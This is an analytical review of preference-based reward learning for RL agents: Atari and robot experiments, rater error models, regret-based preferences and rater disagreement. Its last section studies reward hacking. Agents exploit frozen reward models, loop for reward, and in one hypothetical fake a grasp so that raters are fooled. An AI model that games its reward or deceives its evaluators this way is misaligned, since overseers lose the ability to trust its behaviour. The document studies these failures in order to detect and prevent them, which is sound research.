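In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the result with 1,400 labels may also come from subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus. They describe adding this bonus when an agent learns from the reward model, so the agents trained on the true reward probably explored less. A fairer test would have given both groups the same bonus.

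Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the task. On the Ant task, however, the agent trained with human labels did much better than those trained with synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction that labelers prefer clips in which the robot stands upright. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful, perhaps because an agent could make up for losing it by running faster, while labelers were told to always put posture ahead of speed.

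The contractors in the Ant experiment knew that posture matters because they had read it in their instructions. A programmer could have built the same priority into the synthetic labels. So although the result is often cited as a case of people teaching better than a formula, it is better evidence that a rule can be easier to express in a sentence than as a term in a reward formula.

Contractors gave the feedback for six of the eight robot tasks. One of the paper's authors gave it for the other two, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

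### Atari games

The Atari games needed more labels than the robot tasks and gave more mixed results. Agents trained on human labels received 5,500. (The paper's description of the Atari experiment repeats the synthetic label counts from the robot tasks, but its results refer to 3,300 and 5,500.) Each comparison uses two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of a 50-million-step run.

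With synthetic labels, the games fall into four groups:

- In BeamRider and Pong, agents matched or came close to training on the game score with only 3,300 labels.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they eventually came near that level but learned more slowly.
- In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they never reached it, though they improved a good deal. The SpaceInvaders agent often passed the first level, and the Breakout agent scored 20, or 50 with enough labels.
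- In Enduro, they had as much difficulty as agents trained on the score itself.

On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels. Often 5,500 human labels gave about the same result as 3,300 synthetic ones. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

In Enduro, the agent trained on the contractors' labels beat the one that the same algorithm trained on the score. Random play hardly ever gets the car past another, so neither the score nor labels computed from it give the agent much to learn from at first. The contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, so their labels rewarded the approach as well as the overtaking.

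Leike and colleagues describe the Enduro agent as superhuman in their 2017 summary. Christiano and colleagues point out that its results are comparable to those of deep Q-learning trained on the game's ordinary score. The contractors' feedback therefore helped with a weakness of one algorithm that could also have been reduced by using a different algorithm.

Leike and colleagues also write that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Q\*bert and Breakout. This description fits Q\*bert with human labels but seems harsh for Breakout. With enough synthetic labels, the agent reached 50 points in Breakout, while the expert game tester who later recorded demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues averaged 38.

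### How much one run can show

Two runs of deep reinforcement learning that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. The seed is a number that starts the random number generator, and it determines the network's initial weights and which actions the agent happens to try. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on the HalfCheetah robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Christiano and colleagues also used TRPO for their robots, and the Cheetah is one of their tasks.

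Averages over three or five runs were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer. But averages over so few runs are weak evidence for small differences, such as the slight advantage of training with 1,400 labels over training with the true reward, and a single run is even weaker evidence.

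*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Rahtz's attempt to train agents from human preferences. Near the end of the project, he went back to his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and ran three more copies of a job that had worked. Only one succeeded. At that rate, an experimenter who runs the job once will see it fail two times out of three, and may blame the labels.

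For the same reason, we can't tell from the 2017 data how much the raters contributed to the Q\*bert failure. The game's confusing clips may explain it, but an unlucky seed could produce the same result. A run with human feedback also depends on how the contractors happened to work, as the Hopper's irregular learning curve showed.

In most of the fifteen runs with human labels, the agent learned the task well enough to be compared with agents that had perfect labels. Luck could hardly explain so many successes. Taken together, the runs support the claim that deep reinforcement learning can work with a few hundred to a few thousand human comparisons, but they provide little evidence about how human and synthetic labels compare on any particular task.

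### Behaviours that had no score

Christiano and colleagues went on to teach three behaviours for which they had no reward function, using the same settings as before:

| Behaviour | Queries | Outcome, as its authors describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900 | Consistently flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of a person's time |
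| Car in Enduro keeps level with the traffic | about 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode, but changes in the background confuse it |

The two robots needed about as many queries as the benchmark tasks. The Enduro agent needed fewer labels than the agents that learned to play the game, and only 4 million frames of experience. Keeping level with other cars is also a useful test because the game's own score rewards overtaking. If the agent had been picking up the score from the screen, it would have driven past the other cars.

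The evidence of success is a set of videos. The researchers chose the behaviours, gave the feedback and judged the results by eye. They do not report how often a flip failed or how many training runs they tried. A video is good evidence that an agent can do a backflip, since it would be very unlikely to do one by chance, but it does not show how reliably the method would produce a backflip again, or whether someone who had not built the system could have taught it.

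In his reproduction, Rahtz taught an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro in about two and a half hours. He spent the first hour giving 500 labels on the behaviour of a random policy. The reward model then trained on those labels for half an hour, and the agent trained for another hour while he continued labelling. He ended each episode before the weather changed, to avoid the confusion that the original paper mentions. His version left out the ensemble, the adaptive weight penalty, the falling label rate and the correction for random answers, so this behaviour, at least, does not depend on any of them.

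He was again both the builder and the rater, however. By the end he had labelled clips of nearly every position the car could take on the road, so he suggests that the reward model might simply have memorised them. If so, the success shows that a person can label a small task almost completely, but not that a reward model can work on tasks where the person sees only a tiny part of the possible behaviour.

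Lee and colleagues later used human feedback to teach PEBBLE agents behaviours that are hard to specify as a reward. But they observed in 2021 that human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning was not widely used, because people could not easily provide enough feedback.

Training for all these behaviours also benefited from familiar simulators. The settings of the reinforcement learning algorithms came from earlier work on the same robots and games, where other researchers could tune them against the true reward. On a task with no reward function, researchers would have to find settings that work by relying on human judgement of whether training is going well.

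### Adding demonstrations

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues returned to Atari, using deep Q-learning instead of the 2017 algorithm. They kept six of the seven games, dropped SpaceInvaders because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. They gave each agent 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or about 1,130 labels, nearly all of them synthetic, and ran each experiment three times.

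Agents trained only on preferences made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, more labels did not help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb and jump across most of a room to fetch a key before scoring any points. An agent that moves at random almost never gets there, so comparisons between clips of its play mostly end in ties. A reward model trained on ties learns to reward everything equally. This gives the agent no signal to change its behavior, and the next clips look the same.

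To break this circle, Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of the tester playing three to nine games. The agent first learns to imitate the recordings. The first labels then compare clips of the agent's own play, which now contain many more events worth comparing. The recordings stay in the agent's memory throughout training, and a separate term in its loss pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above the values of the other actions. In some experiments, the program also paired each of the first clips with a clip from a recording and automatically labelled the recording as better. With 500 initial pairs, or 1,000 clips, this produced 1,000 extra labels.

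Demonstrations greatly improved performance in the three exploration games and in Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the fewest labels did better than agents with six times as many labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. In most of the other games demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro they lowered scores because the tester played rather badly. Gradually removing the imitation term raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents still needed it.

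Agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences outperformed agents trained by imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so with every number of labels tested. In Private Eye, training on preferences seriously damaged the policy learned by imitation unless the automatic labels were included.

Ibarz and colleagues also compare their agents with agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on the true reward. The table lists average scores for the version with 6,800 automatic labels and for the tester.

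| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Game tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

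Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other seven games. In those seven, they reached between 4% (Seaquest) and 79% (Beamrider) of the true-reward agents' score, well short of the near parity on the robots in 2017. The learning algorithm, as well as the reward model, limited the scores. In five of the six games where the tester beat the learned-reward agent, the tester also beat the agent trained on the true reward.

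Ibarz and colleagues object that the comparison is unequal, because their labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agent received a reward at every step. They say that an agent allowed to see the true reward on only 1% of its steps would perform very poorly, though they give no figures. Comparing their agent with that one would show how much the reward model adds by extending a few judgements to unlabelled steps. The table is more useful for estimating how much performance an agent loses when it has to learn the reward.

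They describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, based on a comparison with one tester, who lost to the computer at Pong by an average of eight points. The Breakout average of 85 would also be superhuman by that standard, since the tester's best score was 79. But the Breakout score varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could send the ball through a gap and let it bounce around behind the wall.

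In a smaller set of runs, again one per condition, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the labels. Their labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. An agent could learn what the contractor wanted and still score low, because the contractor's idea of good play could differ from the game's scoring.

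All of these human runs also included demonstrations, so the finding that preferences alone fail in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye comes entirely from runs in which a program labeled two clips equal whenever neither earned points. The 2017 contractors had helped an Enduro agent start learning before it scored any points, by preferring clips that showed progress. Ibarz and colleagues did not test whether people could do the same in the exploration games without demonstrations.

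## Mistaken labels and mistaken assumptions about raters

In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on contractors' labels did clearly worse than agents trained on synthetic ones. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score. The reward model may fail to fit the labels, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, and both can happen even with synthetic labels. Human raters may also make mistakes, or want something other than a high score. The reward model also assumes that raters compare clips only by the rewards collected inside them. Knox and colleagues raise the possibility that a careful rater who wants exactly what the task requires still chooses by a different rule.

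Random mistakes partly cancel out as more labels are collected. But a rater with a different goal will keep giving labels that favor that goal, and if the formula used to interpret the labels is wrong, collecting more careful answers won't correct it.

### Random slips

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their contractors' labels. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they added errors to synthetic labels at various rates, in runs with 6,800 labels and demonstrations. Error rates similar to the contractors' had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, which explains part of the poor result with human labels in that game.

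That game is probably vulnerable because most of its labels are ties, so a handful of wrong labels could outweigh the few from which the reward model can learn what to reward.

The reward model in these runs already allowed for random answers, but the allowance amounts to 5% wrong labels, the bottom of the observed range. Suppose raters choose a far better clip only 90% of the time. Solving

$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.05 = 0.9$$

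gives $\hat P$ = 0.944, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.8, however large the true difference is. To allow for 10% wrong labels, the model would have to assume that raters answer at random 20% of the time.

The paper does not explain how Ibarz and colleagues identified mistaken labels. If they compared the labels with the game score, some of the labels they counted as mistakes may have been deliberate choices by a contractor who valued something other than the score.

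### Simulated teachers

For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that imitates several kinds of imperfect rater. It knows the true reward *r* and answers each query in four steps:

1. If even the better clip earns less than a set threshold, the program skips the query.
2. If the two clips' rewards differ by less than another threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws a preference at random, using the formula below.
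4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of that preference.

For clips of *H* steps, the probability of preferring clip 1 is

$$P = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)}.$$

The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and in the limit of infinite β the teacher always picks the clip with the higher sum. Unlike the agent's discount factor, γ here gives *earlier* steps less weight, to imitate a rater who mostly remembers how a clip ended. With γ = 0.9, a step ten steps before the end has about a third of the weight of the last one.

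Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher and change one thing at a time:

| Teacher | Departure from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Noisy | β = 1, so close calls are nearly random |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1, so one answer in ten is wrong |
| Skipping | Discards pairs in which neither clip is good |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 |

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and their PPO version of the 2017 method, on four tasks: making the simulated robots Walker and Quadruped walk, and having a robot arm press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They ran each algorithm ten times per setting. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm tasks by success rate. They averaged only the middle half of the runs so that a few extreme ones would not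 skew the average.

Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and noisy ones. The result for the noisy teacher is more surprising, because this teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly as the reward model assumes. When one clip is better by 1, the teacher still picks the worse clip 27% of the time. In theory, the frequency of wrong answers is informative, but when labels are limited, the wrong answers can do more harm than good.

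Mistakes in 10% of labels hurt these agents, although similar rates hardly mattered in most Atari games. One reason may be that the loss Lee and colleagues give for their reward models doesn't allow for random answers. If a teacher picks the better clip at most 90% of the time, the formula without that allowance implies that no two clips differ in reward by more than log 9, or about 2.2. The Atari agents also had demonstrations, which could have helped them act well when the learned reward was wrong. Neither paper tests these explanations.

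On Quadruped, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A tie trains the reward model to score the two clips similarly, so it doesn't have to learn a distinction that hardly matters. This supports giving raters the "tie" and "can't tell" keys, at least on hard tasks.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real raters are likely to have several of these faults at once. A person would also presumably make more mistakes on confusing pairs than on obvious ones, whereas the mistaken teacher is equally likely to get either wrong. If one kind of scene regularly confuses people, their errors may all be in the same direction, in which case collecting more labels will not cancel them out.

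### When raters reward the wrong thing

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor tried to steer the agent by marking down clips in which it died, although the game's score does not penalise death. The agent became passive. This can happen because an agent that stands still avoids the penalty for dying, while one that seeks rewards risks it. For example, if an attempt to fetch the key succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise ends in death, it is worth making only if the learned reward for the key is more than 19 times the learned penalty for dying, and comparisons convey such ratios poorly.

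The contractor may only have been following instructions. Under the 2017 instructions, a clip showing even a frame of the agent's death was definitely bad. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors, as in 2017, to judge only what the clips show. If they also kept the rule about deaths, the error was in the task description.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractor cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent learned to let the ball go sometimes because the restart offered an easy hit. In games that are hard to explore, the contractor preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, although they had expected such preferences to be an advantage of human labels.

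Raters' own ideas about good play had helped in Enduro in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues think the same probably happened in Beamrider. They offer no rule for predicting when such ideas will help or harm, but potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, suggests one. Without discounting, the rewards it adds sum to zero whenever the agent returns to an earlier state, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. A rater who prefers getting closer to the next car in Enduro presumably also dislikes falling behind it. If so, repeatedly approaching the same car earns nothing extra. In Pong, by contrast, the agent can hit the ball, lose it and hit the next one, collecting a reward each time.

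The Ant robot can collect the reward for upright posture indefinitely by standing still. But the instructions also had raters rank upright robots by speed, so a running Ant ranks above a standing one. A preference is dangerous when the agent can satisfy it completely without doing the task and no other preference compensates.

Some differences between a rater's judgement and the score are harmless. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward, summed over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the contractor's labels did not distinguish clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two, whereas synthetic labels did. Over 1,000 steps, however, the reward models trained on each kind of label both followed the score well. Hero showed a similar pattern.

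The evidence for misdirected shaping comes from one training run per condition and the researchers' reading of the labels. The Pong results also complicate this explanation, because the agent improved significantly when the contractor gave more labels. If the contractor's aim had been the only problem, more labels should have taught the agent to pursue that aim more reliably, without necessarily improving its score.

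### Two clips with the same reward

Suppose a rover has to reach a flag. It receives a reward of −1 for every step, +10 for reaching the flag and −50 for driving off a cliff. The episode ends when it reaches the flag or falls off the cliff. Two clips begin at the same spot, four steps from the flag. In one, the rover takes two steps towards the flag. In the other, it takes two steps in the opposite direction and stops at the cliff edge.

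Each clip has two steps and a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that raters will choose each of them half the time. But most people would surely prefer the clip in which the rover approaches the flag. Knox and colleagues argue that people typically consider how good the decisions in a clip were and where they lead, as well as the rewards collected along the way. In games such as chess, where the reward comes only at the end, nearly all short clips have the same summed reward.

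They propose the formula from which Hejna and colleagues later derived contrastive preference learning. It uses regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. If *V*\* and *Q*\* are the values of states and actions for an agent that acts optimally, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

and the probability of preferring clip 1 is the logistic function of regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹). If nothing in the environment is random, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

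$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The rover's best option from the starting point is to drive four steps to the flag, so *V*\* = 10 − 4 = 6. The good clip ends two steps from the flag, where *V*\* = 8, and its regret is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0. The bad clip ends six steps from the flag, where *V*\* = 4, and its regret is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4. The formula predicts that raters will prefer the good clip 98% of the time.

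In an example from Knox and colleagues, the worse of two driving clips has the higher summed reward. In the first clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's sum, while the first clip ends before the crash can lower its sum.

Regret also separates a good decision from a lucky one. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high reward but made a poor choice. In the gamble discussed earlier, error-free comparisons of summed reward could not show whether the agent should take the risk. Comparisons based on regret can, because raters prefer a worthwhile gamble to the safe action even in clips where it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels from raters who judge by regret, the fitted reward function always has the same optimal policies as the true one. The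 proof relies on the fact that clips with zero regret are exactly those in which every action is optimal.

### How people actually chose

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Roads cost 1 or 2 per cell, coins earn 1 and roadblocks cost 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or been too inattentive, 50 people and 1,812 preferences remained.

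The researchers measured how well each formula predicted held-out answers. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to average probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. The averages are geometric, and ties lower them for every formula. Regret predicted better than summed reward, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

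A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People's choices still correlated, at about 0.3 or more, with how much the van's prospects improved during a clip. Chance is very unlikely to explain this correlation, which should not exist if people looked only at the sum.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers. The regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward formula with training sets of about 18 to 90 labels, and both always did with about 180 or more. These results include a second batch of pairs that the researchers collected solely to improve the summed-reward formula's performance. Without this batch, that formula produced policies worse than random driving.

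The study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but weaker evidence of how much this matters in a large task. The participants knew the value of every event and had driven the van themselves, so they had a fair idea of where each route would lead. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because *V*\* and *Q*\* depend on the reward function being learned, and every change to that function requires a new estimate of optimal behaviour. On the small grid, Knox and colleagues could approximate optimal behaviour by reusing a fixed set of policies.

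### Why the wrong formula can still work

If people judge by regret, it may seem odd that the 2017 method worked at all. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when an algorithm reads such judgements as sums of reward. For the simplest case, the answer follows from the definitions. Regret is minus the sum of the optimal advantages *A*\* = *Q*\* − *V*\*, so the two formulas have the same form, with *A*\* in place of *r*. A reward model that fits regret-based labels perfectly will therefore learn the advantages and call them rewards. If nothing in the environment is random, and without discounting,

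$$A^*(s, a) = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

This is the true reward plus potential shaping, with *V*\* as the potential. The best policy stays the same, and the task becomes easier to learn. In the example, the rover gets 0 for each step towards the flag and −2 for each step away, so it no longer has to look ahead.

But the misreading has drawbacks. The undetermined constant is still a problem, because if the model adds more than 1 to every step, the rover does best by driving back and forth forever. The learned reward also depends on the layout. A new wall between the rover and the flag changes which steps are good, although the task and its true reward stay the same.

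The argument also depends on raters judging how much the situation *improves* during a clip. A rater who prefers clips that end in a good position will favour a rover that sits near the flag over one that sits far away. The reward model can fit this preference only by rewarding the rover for every step it spends near the flag, and the rover may then stay there instead of finishing. Some of the reward pits in the Atari experiments may have arisen this way, though Ibarz and colleagues did not test this.

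### What the rater has to know

Knox and colleagues point out that the regret formula assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which becomes less plausible when they lack expertise. Assmus and colleagues start from this objection and propose an alternative in which raters consider where the agent they are watching is likely to end up. Someone who watches an agent can learn how it tends to behave without knowing the best policy.

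The regret above would be the same if the rover had stopped in an open field instead of at the cliff edge, because it is calculated as if a perfect driver takes over there and turns round. A rater who expects the rover to keep going would also count the last step and the fall, which carry a total penalty of 51. In the table, higher values are better, and the last row leaves out discounting.

| What the rater judges | What the rater has to know | Clip towards the flag | Clip towards the cliff |
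|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | The value of each event in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Regret (with the sign reversed) | The best action at every step | 0 | −4 |
| Reward plus the watched agent's future | How this agent will probably continue | 6 | −53 |

Assmus and colleagues' assumption is more plausible for raters who are new to the task. However, they tested it only with simulated preferences that already followed it, so their experiments cannot show that people choose this way. The formula also doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip can win because it began in a better position.

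### Changing the rater instead of the formula

If people don't choose according to the formula, one could also teach them to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this in the same delivery game. In the first experiment, with around 40 people per group, the screen displayed either the summed reward or the regret of each clip. Nobody told the participants to use the number, but their answers moved significantly towards the formula behind it. Reward functions learned from these answers also led to near-optimal driving more often than those from a control group. This works only as a demonstration, because displaying these numbers requires knowing the true reward, and anyone who knows it doesn't need raters.

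The next experiment taught each group of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities. Both groups came to follow their formula more closely, but learning improved only with the regret group's labels and got worse with those from the group taught to use summed reward. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguities of summed reward, such as the undetermined constant.

Training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People taught to use summed reward still did so, but people taught to use regret followed it no more closely than the control group did. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is laborious to calculate. The untrained control group also fitted the regret formula better than the group trained on summed reward fitted the summed reward formula.

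The easiest intervention is to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes shifted people's choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward, while the question about decisions had no significant effect. Both questions led to better reward functions than the neutral one, although the researchers judged this from the learning curves without a statistical test.

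In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards in a clip and where it ends. The question instead moved people's answers significantly towards regret. The groups were small, so the exact wordings matter less than the general finding that the question affects the answer. The 2017 contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", which resembles the question about outcomes, so they may have judged by summed reward more than the participants in these studies did.

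### Raters who disagree

The discussion so far has treated the labels as if they came from one person, but several raters usually contribute, and the reward model fits a single reward function to all their answers. Suppose 100 people compare two backflips, one high but with a clumsy landing, the other low and clean, and 60 prefer the high one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of log(60/40), or 0.41. It would give the same difference if all 100 raters found the high flip slightly better but each chose it only 60% of the time, so the model cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from uncertainty within each rater.

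The agent then maximises the pooled reward. If it can produce either flip, it will learn the high one and perform it nearly every time, rather than 60% of the time. With online labelling, clean low flips become rare in the clips, so the forty raters who prefer them have fewer chances to choose them.

Pooling raters' preferences can also produce circular preferences, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three flips A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three flips the same reward.

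Raters who answer more queries also have more influence, since a contractor who answers three times as many has three times as many terms in the loss. Written instructions can settle some conflicts in advance, as the Ant rule does by putting posture before speed, but they leave room for interpretation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research on language models in which annotators interpreted the same principles differently. It also cites other studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

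Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But this takes three answers per pair, and the results of Ibarz and colleagues suggest that removing the errors would have helped little in most of the Atari games. The extra answers might be more useful on new pairs. Repetition makes more sense in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where a few informative labels matter a great deal.

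Assmus and colleagues collect 50 answers per pair, but an estimate of a true difference of 1 still has a sampling error of about 0.3 in either direction. They describe the number of answers as the number of human evaluators, but their simulated evaluators all share the same reward function. With real people, a vote of 35 to 15 could result from a moderate preference that everyone shares or from strong disagreement, and the policy update would be the same in both cases.

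Asking each rater the same question twice would help to show why raters disagree. If raters contradict themselves, the question is hard or they are careless, but if they each repeat their own answer and still differ from one another, they want different things. The 2017 database could not support this check because its entries, as the paper describes them, do not record who gave each answer.

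## How agents exploit the reward model, and how to test for it

An agent can earn a high predicted reward for bad behaviour in two ways. It can find behaviour that the reward model overrates but a rater would reject at once. It can also find behaviour that looks better than it is, which fools the rater, so the model predicts a high rating and is correct. Both count as reward hacking, and both show up on a graph as a high predicted return and a low true one. To tell them apart, one can show the rater clips of the behaviour. If the rater marks them down, the reward model has mispredicted the rater.

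When the reward model overrates behaviour that raters would reject, more labels fix the error, because raters mark that behaviour as worse and its predicted reward falls. More labels can reinforce the error if the behaviour also fools the raters. Suppose a robot hand only appears to hold an object, and raters prefer this to an obvious miss 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for the fake grasp is then higher than the reward for the miss by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Ten times as many labels would give the same difference with less uncertainty, so the agent would learn to fake the grasp more reliably.

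### Into unlabelled territory

A reward model is accurate, at best, for behaviour that resembles the labelled clips. Its predictions for other behaviour are guesses, some of which are too high, and an agent that maximises predicted reward will tend to find those. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 unfamiliar behaviours, all equally bad, and the model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is typically about 2.5, and the agent will pick the behaviour with that error. With 1,000 behaviours, the largest error is typically about 3.2, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

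The best-known case comes from the 2017 ablation study, in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

They attribute the rallies to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's later behaviour differed from the behaviour in the labelled clips. This is plausible for Pong, where an untrained agent loses nearly every point, so early clips show many lost points and hardly any scored ones. A model trained on them can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that scoring one is good. No play would then earn a higher predicted reward than an endless rally. Leike and colleagues put more weight on overestimation. Once the labels stop, the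 model has to estimate rewards for situations without any feedback, and it may set them too high. Either account would explain the rallies, and neither report includes a measurement that would distinguish between them.

The labels in that study were synthetic, so every one of them was correct. They simply covered the wrong behaviour.

### Frozen reward models

The Pong reward model had been trained only on data from the beginning of the agent's training. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model is safe to reuse after it has been trained on data from a whole successful run. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the best run with the full label schedule and froze it (stopped updating it). They then used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

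The new agent, trained on a finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished model should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learning curves for these three games, each from a single run, show the predicted return rising dramatically while the game score collapses, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

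Ibarz and colleagues trace some of these loopholes to the timing of the predicted reward. The labels only loosely determine which frame within a clip gets the reward. If the model rewards approaching a key instead of picking it up, the total reward is still right for an agent that always goes on to take the key. But a new agent might approach, back off and approach again, collecting the reward each time.

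Online labelling tends to close such a loophole. Once the agent uses it often, clips of it appear among the queries and are labelled as worse, and the updated model stops rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to make it fail. Here the agent produces those inputs by seeking the highest predicted reward. The paper reports persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concludes that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games.

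However, new labels correct the reward model only after the agent has started exploiting it. Even with online labels, the score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. A rare exploit can also go unnoticed. At the end of the full schedule, the formula for the label rate gives about five pairs, or ten clips, per 100,000 steps. If an exploit appears in one clip in a hundred, those ten clips have about a 10% chance of including it.

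Labels collected during training correct the reward model only on the kinds of behaviour that the agent produced. When labelling ends, that agent's policy may be fine to use, but the reward model may still describe the task poorly. Anyone who trains the agent further, switches to another learning algorithm or changes the environment may need to start labelling again.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

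A reward model can also predict labels almost perfectly by relying on the wrong feature, one that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data. Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

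Tien and colleagues recorded a skilled agent with varying amounts of randomness added to its actions, which gave runs ranging from good to bad. A program then compared pairs of runs by their true reward. This gave the reward model 52,326 labelled pairs, far more than any model had in the 2017 experiments. The model's inputs also contained everything needed to compute the true reward. They then froze the model, trained agents on it for a million steps and averaged the results over three training runs.

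| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad agent a higher return than it gave the agent trained on the true reward. In Reacher, for example, the bad agent earned 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The algorithm had found behaviour that the model rated highly, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures.

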